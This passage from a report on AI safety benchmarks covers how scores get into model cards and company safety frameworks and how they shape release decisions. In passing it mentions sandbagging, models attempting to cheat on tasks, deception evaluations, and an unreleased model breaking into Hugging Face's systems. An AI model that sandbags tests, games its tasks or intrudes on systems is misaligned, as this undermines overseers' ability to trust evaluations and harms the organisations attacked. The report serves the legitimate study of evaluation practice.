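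Agreement also depended on the type of harm. If two benchmarks both measure privacy violations, their privacy rankings of models should match each other more closely than either matches the same benchmark's rankings for unrelated harms. Only four of the ten categories passed this check, all narrowly. Fraud scores had an average correlation of 0.84 between benchmarks, against 0.81 with other categories in the same benchmark. For privacy, the figures were 0.29 and 0.69. Categories with the same name did not always contain the same kind of prompt, so some of the disagreement may come from labelling.

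The experiment had no human verdicts to compare the scorers with, so it cannot show which one is right. But it gives builders a good reason to publish the full scoring setup and to recheck the judge as models' answers change. The choice of prompts also matters. Scorers agreed most about the two prompt sets whose builders had favoured requests with specific, checkable answers or achievable harms, and least about the set selected with the help of a toxicity detector.

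### From a score to a laboratory bench

Even a consistent score may not predict harm. By 2025 the best models were outperforming experts on biology benchmarks, raising concern that they could help a novice make a virus. Hong and colleagues tested a version of that claim in a real laboratory between June and August 2025.

Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and had their safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions and work on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no protocols, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed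 the samples did not know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI did (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%), so there was no sign of a benefit (P = 0.759). The AI group did better at growing cells, by 68.8% to 55.3%, but this difference was also not statistically significant (P = 0.059). A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which ranges from a modest hindrance to more than a doubling.

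The trial was too small because fewer participants succeeded than its planners had expected. They had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. At the actual success rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The planners had consulted experts and run a pilot, which suggests that guessing a human baseline is risky even with preparation. Participants with AI also got further through most of the procedures, which a simple count of completions doesn't show.

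Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between benchmark scores and laboratory results. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language, whereas novices may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer. Novices may also use the models poorly. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image for analysis. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video is better at showing how to handle cells.

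These results weaken the inference that a model that beats experts on a test will also let a beginner do the work, but they don't show that biology benchmarks are useless. Participants could switch freely among several strong models, so the trial couldn't test whether models with higher scores give more help. It also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and simplified some tasks. Above all, it used models from mid-2025. Companies have since released much stronger ones, and Hong and colleagues caution against treating their estimate as a worst case.

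### Where adoption and validity pull apart

Clear documentation, recorded versions and Inspect support make a test easier to run and its results easier to check. Other design choices involve a trade-off between these two goals.

| Choice | Easier to adopt | More valid | Possible compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Short tasks on a computer | Realistic work over days or weeks | Use an occasional trial to check the short test |
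| Scoring | Automatic | Expert judgement | Automatic scoring, with experts checking a sample |
| Result | One number | Separate results by harm and severity, with uncertainty | A headline score with the breakdown beside it |
| Items | Public | Held out | Publish a sample and keep the rest private |
| Effort per run | One attempt at a low setting | Repeated attempts and strong elicitation | Save the full effort for the most capable models |

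The conflict over settings is the hardest to resolve. Participants in the laboratory trial attended 37 sessions on average, more than 22,000 hours in total. No company could repeat that for every model, and the models would be out of date before the results appeared. NIST recommends automated benchmarks particularly for organisations short of time, expertise or money, but acknowledges that these benchmarks cannot meet every objective.

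Vanschoren proposes testing in tiers, reserving the expensive evaluations for models that cross a capability threshold or that developers intend for high-risk uses. This saves money but relies heavily on the cheap first test. If that test clears a dangerous model, nobody runs the evaluation that would have caught it, which is worse than running an unnecessary evaluation on a harmless one. Builders of first-tier tests should therefore set the cut-off low and accept many false alarms.

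## Getting results into model cards

A safety test can be valid and easy to run but never appear in a model card. A score in a card is often the first public sign that a developer has used an outside team's test, so this form of adoption is the easiest to count. The available counts suggest that safety benchmarks seldom appear in model cards, but they miss much of the safety testing that developers do.

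### How often developers report a safety benchmark

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 model cards and technical reports that major developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, released between January 2022 and November 2025. These documents named 190 benchmarks of all kinds, many of which test mathematics, coding or general knowledge. Yu and colleagues found 210 benchmarks for safety alone, so most safety benchmarks have probably never appeared in a major developer's report.

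Even fewer appear regularly. To study saturation, Akhtar and colleagues kept a benchmark from these reports only if it appeared in at least five of them. They also dropped benchmarks with unclear scoring or too little leaderboard data, then added others to fill gaps, and ended up with 60. These give some idea of which kinds of benchmark last, though they aren't a full list of recurring ones. Only AIR-Bench, the test Yu and colleagues examined, which is based on regulations and company policies, is plainly a safety benchmark. TruthfulQA and SimpleQA measure whether a model gets facts right, which some researchers count as safety. Several well-known safety tests are absent: BBQ (social bias), HarmBench and StrongREJECT (resistance to harmful requests), Cybench (hacking) and WMDP (knowledge useful for making weapons). Each either appeared in too few reports or failed another condition.

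Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) makes a more direct comparison. It lists nine capability benchmarks and nine "responsible AI" benchmarks, including the five absent ones, and shows which of them developers had reported for seven well-known models.

| Model | Capability benchmarks reported (of 9) | Responsible-AI benchmarks reported (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8 | 1 |
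| Gemini 3 | 8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 6 | 0 |
| Mistral 3 Large | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 3 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 36 of 63 (57%) | 5 of 63 (8%) |

Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the responsible-AI benchmarks, and only GPT-5.2 had a StrongREJECT score. The choice of benchmarks explains part of the gap, because the capability list includes tests that were already standard across the industry. But *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found a similar gap when it examined 100 model cards by category of information instead of by benchmark. Technical categories appeared in more than 90% of the cards, while safety-critical ones often appeared in fewer than half.

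### What an empty cell can mean

A developer with an empty cell in Stanford HAI's comparison may have run the test privately, reported a different test of the same risk, or published the score in a document the researchers did not count. Grok 4.1 has no marks, even for capability, although its developer, xAI, published documentation for the model that *AI Transparency Atlas* reviewed. A builder who wants to know whether a card includes a particular test can check the card itself.

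WMDP is another reason for caution. Google used it in its June 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025). The blank for Gemini 3 could mean that Google later dropped the test, or that the researchers missed it. Someone tracing WMDP's effect would reach opposite conclusions in the two cases.

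The nine responsible-AI benchmarks also cover only a small part of what developers test. Reed and colleagues compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. The three reports used nine chemistry and biology benchmarks, counting variants of a test as one. Only WMDP is on Stanford HAI's list, so a developer could report the other eight and still get no mark. The list omits many other kinds of work. *AI Transparency Atlas* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 documentation covers attacks by outside testers and evaluations of deception, and that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 documentation covers hacking tests on simulated networks and the model's attempts to cheat on its tasks.

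Stanford HAI acknowledges that developers do a good deal of internal testing but complains that they rarely disclose results on a common set of benchmarks, so outsiders cannot compare models or verify the scores. This is a serious problem for regulators and customers. Internal testing also means that a benchmark team's main competitor is often a developer's own test, which counts of public benchmarks leave out.

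### What builders and company staff report

Benchmark developers may not know who uses their work. In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had developed or maintained safety benchmarks. One was an academic who worked on mental health, and the other four worked in industry on evaluation methodology, bias and toxicity, human well-being, and pluralism (the differences between people's values). One had more than ten years' experience of developing evaluations, one had five to ten, and three had one to five. The video interviews lasted about an hour each and took place between November 2025 and January 2026. Three of the researchers coded the transcripts for common themes.

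Participants thought public benchmarks should guide progress, allow comparisons across the industry and help hold developers to account. They did not know whether their own benchmarks did any of this, or whether anyone used them. The participant who worked on bias and toxicity had uploaded a benchmark to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, and presented it at a conference, but said, "We didn't really know how our benchmark was being used." Even the two participants who had tailored or piloted benchmarks with clients were unsure about wider use.

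The same participant had planned to improve and maintain the benchmark, but lost the incentive without evidence that anyone had adopted it. Only one of the five participants updated a benchmark regularly; the others had made no changes since publication and planned none. If developers avoid outdated tests, this would create a feedback loop in which benchmarks with no visible early use go unmaintained and become less likely to be used later. The interviews document only the first half of that loop, the effect of low visible use on maintenance.

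The industry participants said their companies needed safety evaluations for consequential decisions, but the evaluations they described did not include published benchmarks. The companies relied on red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke failures, and on user logs and feedback, and kept adapting these methods. One participant saw no clear consequence for a bad score on a public safety benchmark and thought corporations often publicised such benchmarks for PR. Another worried that benchmarks could give developers a false sense of safety.

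Li and colleagues think that disagreement about harm helps explain the preference for internal tests. The academic needed training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling to get clinical experts to agree on what counted as harmful. The participant who worked on pluralism thought such disagreement was worth recording, since stereotypes that matter in one part of the world may not matter in another. A company can fit an internal test to its own users, but a public benchmark has to serve companies with different users, and a single answer key may suit few of them.

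Five interviews can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. Li and colleagues recruited mainly through their own professional network and social media, and relied on people's accounts of their own work. Most importantly here, their recruitment notice defined safety benchmarks with examples such as misinformation and hate speech, and no participant listed biology or hacking as a focus. The three model reports from spring 2025 show that large developers do use outside organisations' tests for biological risks, so the finding that companies ignore published benchmarks should not be extended to dangerous capabilities.

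The practitioners Hardy and colleagues interviewed support part of this account from the users' side. They often built internal tools that they considered more relevant than public benchmarks, and they rarely shared those tools. Agreement between benchmark makers and the people who choose whether to use benchmarks makes the pattern more believable. Neither set of interviews can show how often a developer ran a public test and left the score out of its model card.

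### Why some tests get in

The best-supported explanation for why developers adopt a test is that they already have a relationship with its makers. All three reports that Reed and colleagues examined included versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which the nonprofit SecureBio developed to measure how well a model troubleshoots laboratory work. OpenAI and Google used an early variant with slightly different questions, and OpenAI's report came out before SecureBio had published its recommended method, so the two developers probably got the test through direct contact. The other biology tests also fit this explanation. Outside organisations, including the consultancy Deloitte and the technology company Faculty, made or helped to make all nine, and the reports credit some tests jointly to an outside firm and the developer.

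This evidence is indirect. Nobody has compared SecureBio's test with an equally good one from a team without contacts at developers, and developers may have sought SecureBio out because its work was good. Still, a team can plan to build a relationship with a developer by showing it the test before it is finished and asking what would make it useful. This approach is harder to repeat across the field, since a developer's staff can work closely with only a few outside teams at a time.

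There is also some evidence that benchmarks get into model cards because they are useful to developers. Many leading companies have committed to testing for chemical and biological misuse, and they cite the results to support claims about how risky a model is, as McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) explain in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. These companies need a test whether or not the results are favorable. They may also alter the test to suit their needs. For example, OpenAI converted ProtocolQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols, into open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. Builders who want their benchmark in model cards should expect such changes, and could publish a harder version first so that different companies use the same one.

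Many people suspect that developers report whichever results flatter them. McCaslin and colleagues cite cases from ordinary capability benchmarks, in which companies tested several variants of a model to do well on a particular benchmark, or compared their models with rivals' outdated scores. They describe the same behaviour with safety tests only as a future possibility. It is also less clear which results would be flattering on a dangerous-capability evaluation, because a high score suggests that a model is both capable and dangerous.

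Developers may be more likely to be selective about the context they give for scores than about the scores themselves. Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how it compared with people. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. The virology comparison was unequal because the experts had taken a harder version of the test. Leaving out expert scores made the results look less alarming, but it doesn't show that Google intended this.

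Two other explanations are plausible but lack direct evidence. One is that developers are more likely to report a benchmark that already has a harness, the software that runs a test and scores it. A researcher could check whether benchmarks start to appear in model cards soon after someone adds them to Inspect. The other is that developers keep reporting a test out of habit, since staff can reuse the setup and readers can compare the new model with the old one. Comparing successive cards from the same company would test this. WMDP may be a counterexample, if Google did drop it after Gemini 2.5 Pro.

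Third-party rankings may strengthen developers' habit of reporting capability benchmarks. Stanford HAI notes that the best-known public evaluators, such as Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis, concentrate on reasoning, coding, mathematics and tasks that involve images or sound. Customers who follow these rankings would ask why a developer had left out a standard science or coding score, but few customers would notice a missing HarmBench score.

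### Making the reported score informative

Even when a model card includes a test, readers need to know how the developer ran it. OpenAI's report on o3 gave both o3 and the earlier o1 a score of 59% on the virology test, which suggested that o3 was no better at troubleshooting. But OpenAI had asked the models to pick a single correct answer. SecureBio later tested both models with its recommended method, in which a model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier single-answer version had probably reached their ceiling, which hid the improvement.

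STREAM, a reporting standard, would make such differences visible. McCaslin and colleagues developed it in consultation with 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. Its first version has 28 criteria and applies only to chemical and biological benchmarks. The criteria concern the quality of the reporting, so a developer could meet all of them with a poor test.

| Category | What the developer discloses |
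|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The harm in question, the results that would rule a capability in or out, and a sample question with its answer |
| Construction and scoring | The number and type of questions, and how graders or judge models mark them |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards switched on, and the methods used to draw out its full ability |
| Performance | Typical or best scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
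| Baseline | Human scores and how the testers obtained them, or another point of comparison |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what would prove it wrong, the time allowed for interpretation before release, and any notable disagreement |

Some of these details could help an attacker. STREAM lets the developer show those details to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish that body's statement instead.

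Reed and colleagues used STREAM to score the three reports from spring 2025, which predate the standard. Two analysts usually assessed each test separately, the whole group settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object. All three analysts had helped to write STREAM, so this was not an independent trial of it. Sixteen of the 23 criteria in the comparison were at least partly met by one or more reports, but no single test came close to that, so developers could improve their reports a good deal just by copying one another. OpenAI's version of ProtocolQA at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, while none of Google's tests met more than 5 of 19.

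No report met the remaining seven criteria. None gave a sample question, described its elicitation in full, or stated concretely what evidence would overturn its conclusions. The last omission matters most for tracing a benchmark's effect. If a developer wrote down beforehand which score would change its assessment, outsiders could check whether the result had mattered. Without that, a reported score may have had no influence on the developer's conclusion.

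*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) presents a website that gathers existing results from leaderboards, testing software and volunteers, rather than asking developers to fill in another form. Software matches different names for the same model or benchmark, and links each score to the exact subset of questions and scoring rule used to produce it. The site then shows readers whether they could rerun the test, how complete its documentation is, who reported the score, and whether it can be fairly compared with other scores.

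The collection covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of the results, at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test was missing. Where both developers and outsiders had reported the same model on the same benchmark, outsiders supplied 16.6% of these settings on average and developers supplied none. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so nobody could cross-check it. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the site's 5% threshold about half the time.

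The developer was the only source for just 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% on benchmarks for AI agents. Because outsiders run safety benchmarks, one can evidently collect many public scores without appearing in a model card. However, the collection may undercount results from developers, since it depends heavily on leaderboards and volunteers. The EvalEval Coalition, which runs the site, lets anyone flag a wrong or missing number if they supply a source, so a benchmark builder who finds a score in a model card can add it.

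Both schemes are voluntary, and Ghosh and colleagues note that developers have not widely adopted earlier documentation of this kind. Reed and colleagues point out that a developer could fill some of the gaps simply by summarising a benchmark's original paper, for example by stating how many questions it has. To reduce developers' work, the team that built the benchmark could write that summary itself, with the human baseline, the recommended settings and a harmless sample question, and publish it alongside the test for developers to copy into their model cards.

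## Getting a test into a company's safety framework and its decisions

A reported score changes a decision only if somebody at the company treats it as a reason to act. Safety frameworks are meant to settle in advance when somebody should. Most describe the dangerous capability in words, and a few named people judge whether a model has it, using benchmark scores as part of the evidence.

### From a score to a safeguard

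Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry if it can give a novice meaningful help to create a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could provide. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model at this level. For a model at the next level, "Critical", it must also have them in place during development.

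Nobody can observe "meaningful help" directly, so OpenAI's staff begin with automated tests that stand in for it. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI chose beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached the level. Staff can add slower and more expensive evidence, such as expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or assessments by outside evaluators. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests are. It then decides whether the model has reached the level or asks staff to investigate further. The company's leadership can accept or reject the group's recommendations on safeguards, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

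So a score above an indicative threshold obliges the group to investigate seriously, but it doesn't stop anything automatically, and the group may still conclude that the test was a poor one.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, also assigns the final decision to specific people, in this case the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is responsible for carrying out the policy. Before they decide, internal experts draft a report assessing the risks, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. These reports appear every three to six months, and the company publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve a report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models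 already pose.

### Which tests the frameworks name

A benchmark team usually won't find its test named in these documents. OpenAI and Anthropic name no public benchmark as the test for any threshold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 also describes its "critical capability levels" in words. It adds "alert thresholds" on early-warning tests but does not include the tests or the scores. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 is the exception, as it names several public benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test and WMDP.

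| Framework | What triggers action in biology | Public benchmark named | Numerical cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use a known weapon | No | None for a biology test |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Meaningful help for a novice to create a known threat | No | "Indicative thresholds", not given in the framework |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds to expected severe harm | No | "Alert thresholds", not given in the framework |
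| xAI, August 2025 | Too many answers to restricted requests | Yes | Fewer than 1 in 20 answered |

xAI's number limits how often the model answers requests it should refuse, and a second cut-off limits how often the model lies on MASK, a public test of honesty. Neither applies to a dangerous capability, and the framework sets no score on the virology test or WMDP above which xAI must add safeguards. Test builders can therefore get a published cut-off more easily for a test of refusals or honesty than for one of hacking or biology.

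Anthropic argues that AI is developing too fast for it to say in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. It does use numbers to define one threshold, for AI that automates research. A model would meet it by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or by plausibly doubling the speed of AI progress. But these are real-world outcomes, and Anthropic still has to choose how to measure them.

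This flexibility is useful because a company can drop an outdated test without amending its policy. But tests can also enter or leave the process without any public change to the framework, so a builder needs to know the staff who choose them and check each new system card for signs that the selection has changed.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most also used phrases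 such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development.

Stelling and colleagues measured the frameworks against an ideal in which, if an indicator of risk reaches one level, an indicator of how well the safeguards work must reach another. A framework written that way would have an obvious place for a benchmark. The low percentages should be interpreted with some care, because the assessment scored whether a commitment was on paper, not whether it was good or whether the company kept it, and one of the assessors had helped write the scheme behind the criteria. Anthropic has also rewritten its policy since. The finding about wording is more secure, because anyone can check it against the documents, and it matters most to someone trying to predict what effect a score will have.

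### Low scores, high scores and elicitation

Companies have mostly used capability tests to rule out danger because, as Righetti argued, failing such a test is stronger evidence than passing it. The tests measure easier skills that are necessary but not sufficient for helping someone make a weapon. If a model does badly even when skilled testers try hard to get its best performance, it is probably not yet dangerous in this way.

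Some invented numbers show how lopsided the evidence can be. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is over the threshold. With strong elicitation, a model over the threshold gets a low score only 5% of the time, while a model below it gets a low score 40% of the time. By Bayes's rule, the chance that a model with a low score is over the threshold is

(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.40) ≈ 0.03

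and the chance that a model with a high score is over it is

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.60) ≈ 0.28

A low score cuts the estimated chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to 3%, whereas a high score raises it only to 28%. If the testers do a poor job, so that a dangerous model gets a low score 40% of the time and a harmless one 60% of the time, a low score cuts the estimate only to 14%. If models improve until every dangerous model and 95% of harmless ones score high, a high score raises the estimate only to about 21%, so the company learns almost nothing from the usual result.

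How well testers elicit a model's abilities therefore affects how strong the evidence from a test is. OpenAI treats the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound, because people may later find better ways to use the same model. It also uses a cautious upper estimate to allow for sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in tests than in real use. Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts (Anthropic, 2026). The company judged the resulting risk to be low, but the missing techniques made low scores weaker evidence that a model lacked dangerous capabilities.

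A rule-out argument no longer works once models pass the tests behind it, as happened with tests of automated AI research. Anthropic used to report results on a set of research tasks. If a model failed them, that showed it lacked skills it would need to speed up AI development. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview records that this model, like those just before it, beat the top human thresholds on all of the tasks. They could therefore no longer show that the model fell short of the capability threshold. On one task, the model made a piece of code run about 399 times faster, when a 200-fold speed-up was equivalent to eight hours of human work.

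Anthropic still concluded that the model was below the threshold, mainly because staff had used it heavily and did not think it could replace them. They estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but the company calculated that this would less than double the pace of progress, which also depends on computing power. Anthropic held this conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model". Much of the evidence was now judgement that outsiders could not inspect, and no single score would have shown that the company was wrong.

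### The virology test and WMDP

Biology has the longest record of outside tests in this role. WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) consists of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The Virology Capabilities Test is closer to practical work. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development* describes questions that present an experiment, often with an image, and ask what went wrong or what to do next. The test is meant to cover knowledge that laboratory workers need and cannot easily find on the web.

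The virology test has spread further among the companies with the most detailed biology reports. All three spring 2025 reports compared earlier included a version of it, and xAI included both the virology test and WMDP in its Grok 4 model card that August. Anthropic's biology tests for Mythos Preview a year later included the virology test but not WMDP.

Companies may have adopted the virology test partly because they got it through an industry body. TakeOverBench quotes Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the test as "shared across major labs via the Frontier Model Forum". With a channel like this, a test's builder doesn't have to persuade each company separately, and a team could plan to use one. This doesn't explain what a company does with the score.

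The Mythos Preview card does give some idea of that, because Anthropic reported the level at which it would consider each result notable.

| Test | Level considered notable | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.221, the average expert's score | 0.483 | 0.574 |
| Long virology task, first | Above 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Long virology task, second | Above 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
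| Protocol written with the model's help, average critical failures out of 18 | Below 1.8 | 6.6 | 4.3 |

Both models scored more than twice as high as the average expert on the virology test. With a score that high, Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed the lower of its two biology thresholds, which concerns known weapons, but it did not treat the score as proof either. It wrote that it was hard to be confident, and applied its strong safeguards anyway. The exact score mattered less once those were in place. Anthropic says it may analyse a threshold in less depth when it already has the safeguards that the threshold calls for.

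The protocol trial shows that a model can outscore experts on questions without making its users reliable at the task. Biologists with doctorates but no weapons background had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders then looked for 18 kinds of error, any one of which would make the protocol fail. Participants with Mythos Preview made fewer of these errors than those with Opus 4.6, but no one produced a complete protocol. The groups were small, with 12 people using Mythos Preview and 10 using Opus 4.6, so the difference between the models is uncertain. It is clearer that both groups fell short of a working protocol.

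For the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons, Anthropic relied mainly on people. More than a dozen experts tried to develop a catastrophic weapon on paper with the model's help, and rated that help from 0 to 4. Anthropic would have treated ratings of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, as a meaningful sign of danger. No expert gave a 4, and the median was 2. In a separate trial, ten biologists used the model to plan a catastrophic attack, and graders found no plan that was both greatly improved by the model and likely to work. These are the same kind of rule-out result as before, but they took far more effort than an automated benchmark.

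Anthropic also dropped the biology evaluations that Claude Opus 4.5 had already saturated, along with two others. It said all of them had played "only a very limited role" in assessing earlier models. Someone who built one of these tests might have seen it in several system cards in a row and reasonably assumed it had influence.

### Two precautionary decisions in 2025

Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. They include classifiers that screen requests and answers for weapons content, rewards for people who find ways around them, and tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic had clearly ruled out that any earlier model had reached the threshold for these safeguards, but could not do so for Claude Opus 4.

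Tests mattered to this decision, though not mainly through a public benchmark score. In one trial in the Claude Opus 4 system card, participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. The card also reports several other tests, including the virology test. If the trial had shown no benefit from the model, Anthropic might have been able to keep its lighter safeguards. Nothing public suggests that removing the virology test alone would have changed the decision.

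Without any tests, a company that must show that a model is safe enough to release without extra protection would have no evidence to do so. Read literally, such a policy would have required the stronger safeguards earlier. The tests' main effect may therefore have been to let the company release previous models under lighter protection, until the results were no longer reassuring enough in May 2025. Anyone who credits the biology tests with the ASL-3 decision should count both effects.

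OpenAI took a similar step in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on its own computer, as "High" in biology. It acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, and called the decision precautionary. A month earlier, OpenAI executives had said they expected upcoming models to reach the high-risk level soon (Fortune, 2025). Under OpenAI's framework, staff are also supposed to start work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before anyone has formally decided that it has.

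OpenAI would thus probably have made the same decision about this product without any one test. The forecast was probably based on results from earlier models. If so, the tests' influence was gradual and is hard to attribute to a particular score, and an evaluator who compared only the July results with the July decision would miss it.

The laboratory trial of mid-2025 models described earlier casts some doubt on how much danger the two decisions averted, but it came too late to inform either of them. Both companies had chosen to act while they were unsure, accepting the risk of a later result like this one.

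### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. It gave access to a limited group of organisations that maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws before others exploited them. Restricting access was a much larger change than adding a filter, and Anthropic published enough of its reasoning to show which evidence it considered important.

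Benchmark scores were not the main evidence. The model solved every Cybench task Anthropic ran, and the company concluded that the benchmark was no longer informative enough about leading models. The model scored 0.83 on CyberGym, where it had to reproduce known flaws in real software. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 0.67, so this was a clear improvement, but not an obvious reason to withhold a product.

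Anthropic cited direct evidence. During testing, the model had found and exploited zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws still unknown to the software's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers, with very little human guidance. The account of the decision includes no step between these discoveries and the choice to restrict release "based on these findings".

A test built from real flaws gave a similar result. Anthropic had earlier worked with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, to find and patch flaws, and Claude Opus 4.6 had turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. For the new test, staff gave models 50 groups of crashes from the version of Firefox used in that work, with some of the browser's defences removed, and allowed five attempts on each group. Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably, but almost all its successes used the same two bugs,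 so staff removed those and ran the test again. Across both runs, it exploited four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 exploited one. The second run made the result more informative than the success rate alone. Builders of fixed benchmarks could check for tasks that share a shortcut in the same way.

Outside testers also found limits. The model completed a simulated attack on a company network that they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours, which no earlier leading model had done. But it failed on a simulation of industrial control systems and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date test environment. So the decision to restrict the model didn't depend on believing it could break into every system.

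Anthropic would probably have made the same decision without Cybench or CyberGym, but it would have been much less likely to do so if nobody had tried the model on real software. Staff had been using an early version since 24 February and might have noticed the ability anyway, but casual use is a poor substitute for a deliberate search. These are judgements about likelihood, because outsiders have only the company's own account of its motives.

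The framework did not require the decision either. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that the restriction "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements", and the July 2026 version has no separate threshold for cyberattacks. A planner who expected a cyber benchmark to influence decisions through this framework would have missed the actual route. OpenAI does have a cyber threshold. It applied rule-out reasoning to its Astra model when evaluations and expert opinion left it unable to exclude the "Critical" level, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026).

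### When the company interprets its own test

The company that interprets a test result also writes the rules for what that result means, and it loses money if the result is unfavorable. Critics can point to several occasions when a company changed its rules around the time they were about to affect a decision.

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard that ASL-3 required. The standard already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, a small class, and the change excluded sophisticated insiders more broadly. In the Mythos Preview card, the company acknowledged that on "a very literal reading" of its threshold for novel weapons, this model and many others already gave significant help. It argued that this was not what the threshold was for and said it would probably revise the wording, which it did seven weeks later.

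Companies have also changed their larger commitments. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* traces Anthropic's promise to pause to the first version of its policy. Anthropic has since replaced that promise with separate lists of what it plans to do alone and what it recommends for the whole industry. It says it cannot commit to the second list unilaterally, because a careful developer that stopped while others carried on might leave the world less safe. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI began rewriting its framework after Astra neared the "Critical" level and another unreleased model broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already argued that the existing framework was not much of a commitment because it set no level of assurance for safeguards.

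Defenders reply that all of this is known because the companies published their criteria. Anthropic posts old versions of its policy with the changes marked. It disclosed that one round of evaluations had finished three days late, and it pointed out the literal reading of its weapons threshold itself. Without a written threshold, the model could not have crossed one, and critics would have had no revision to object to.

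A revision can tighten one part of a rule and loosen another. The old threshold for novel weapons covered harm far beyond that of COVID-19, while the July 2026 wording is stricter and covers harm comparable to COVID-19 or worse. But the new wording also requires a model to replace one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, which is harder for a model to meet than the old requirement of significant help. A reader would have to compare the two texts to see this, because the announcement of a "revised threshold" doesn't show which way it changed.

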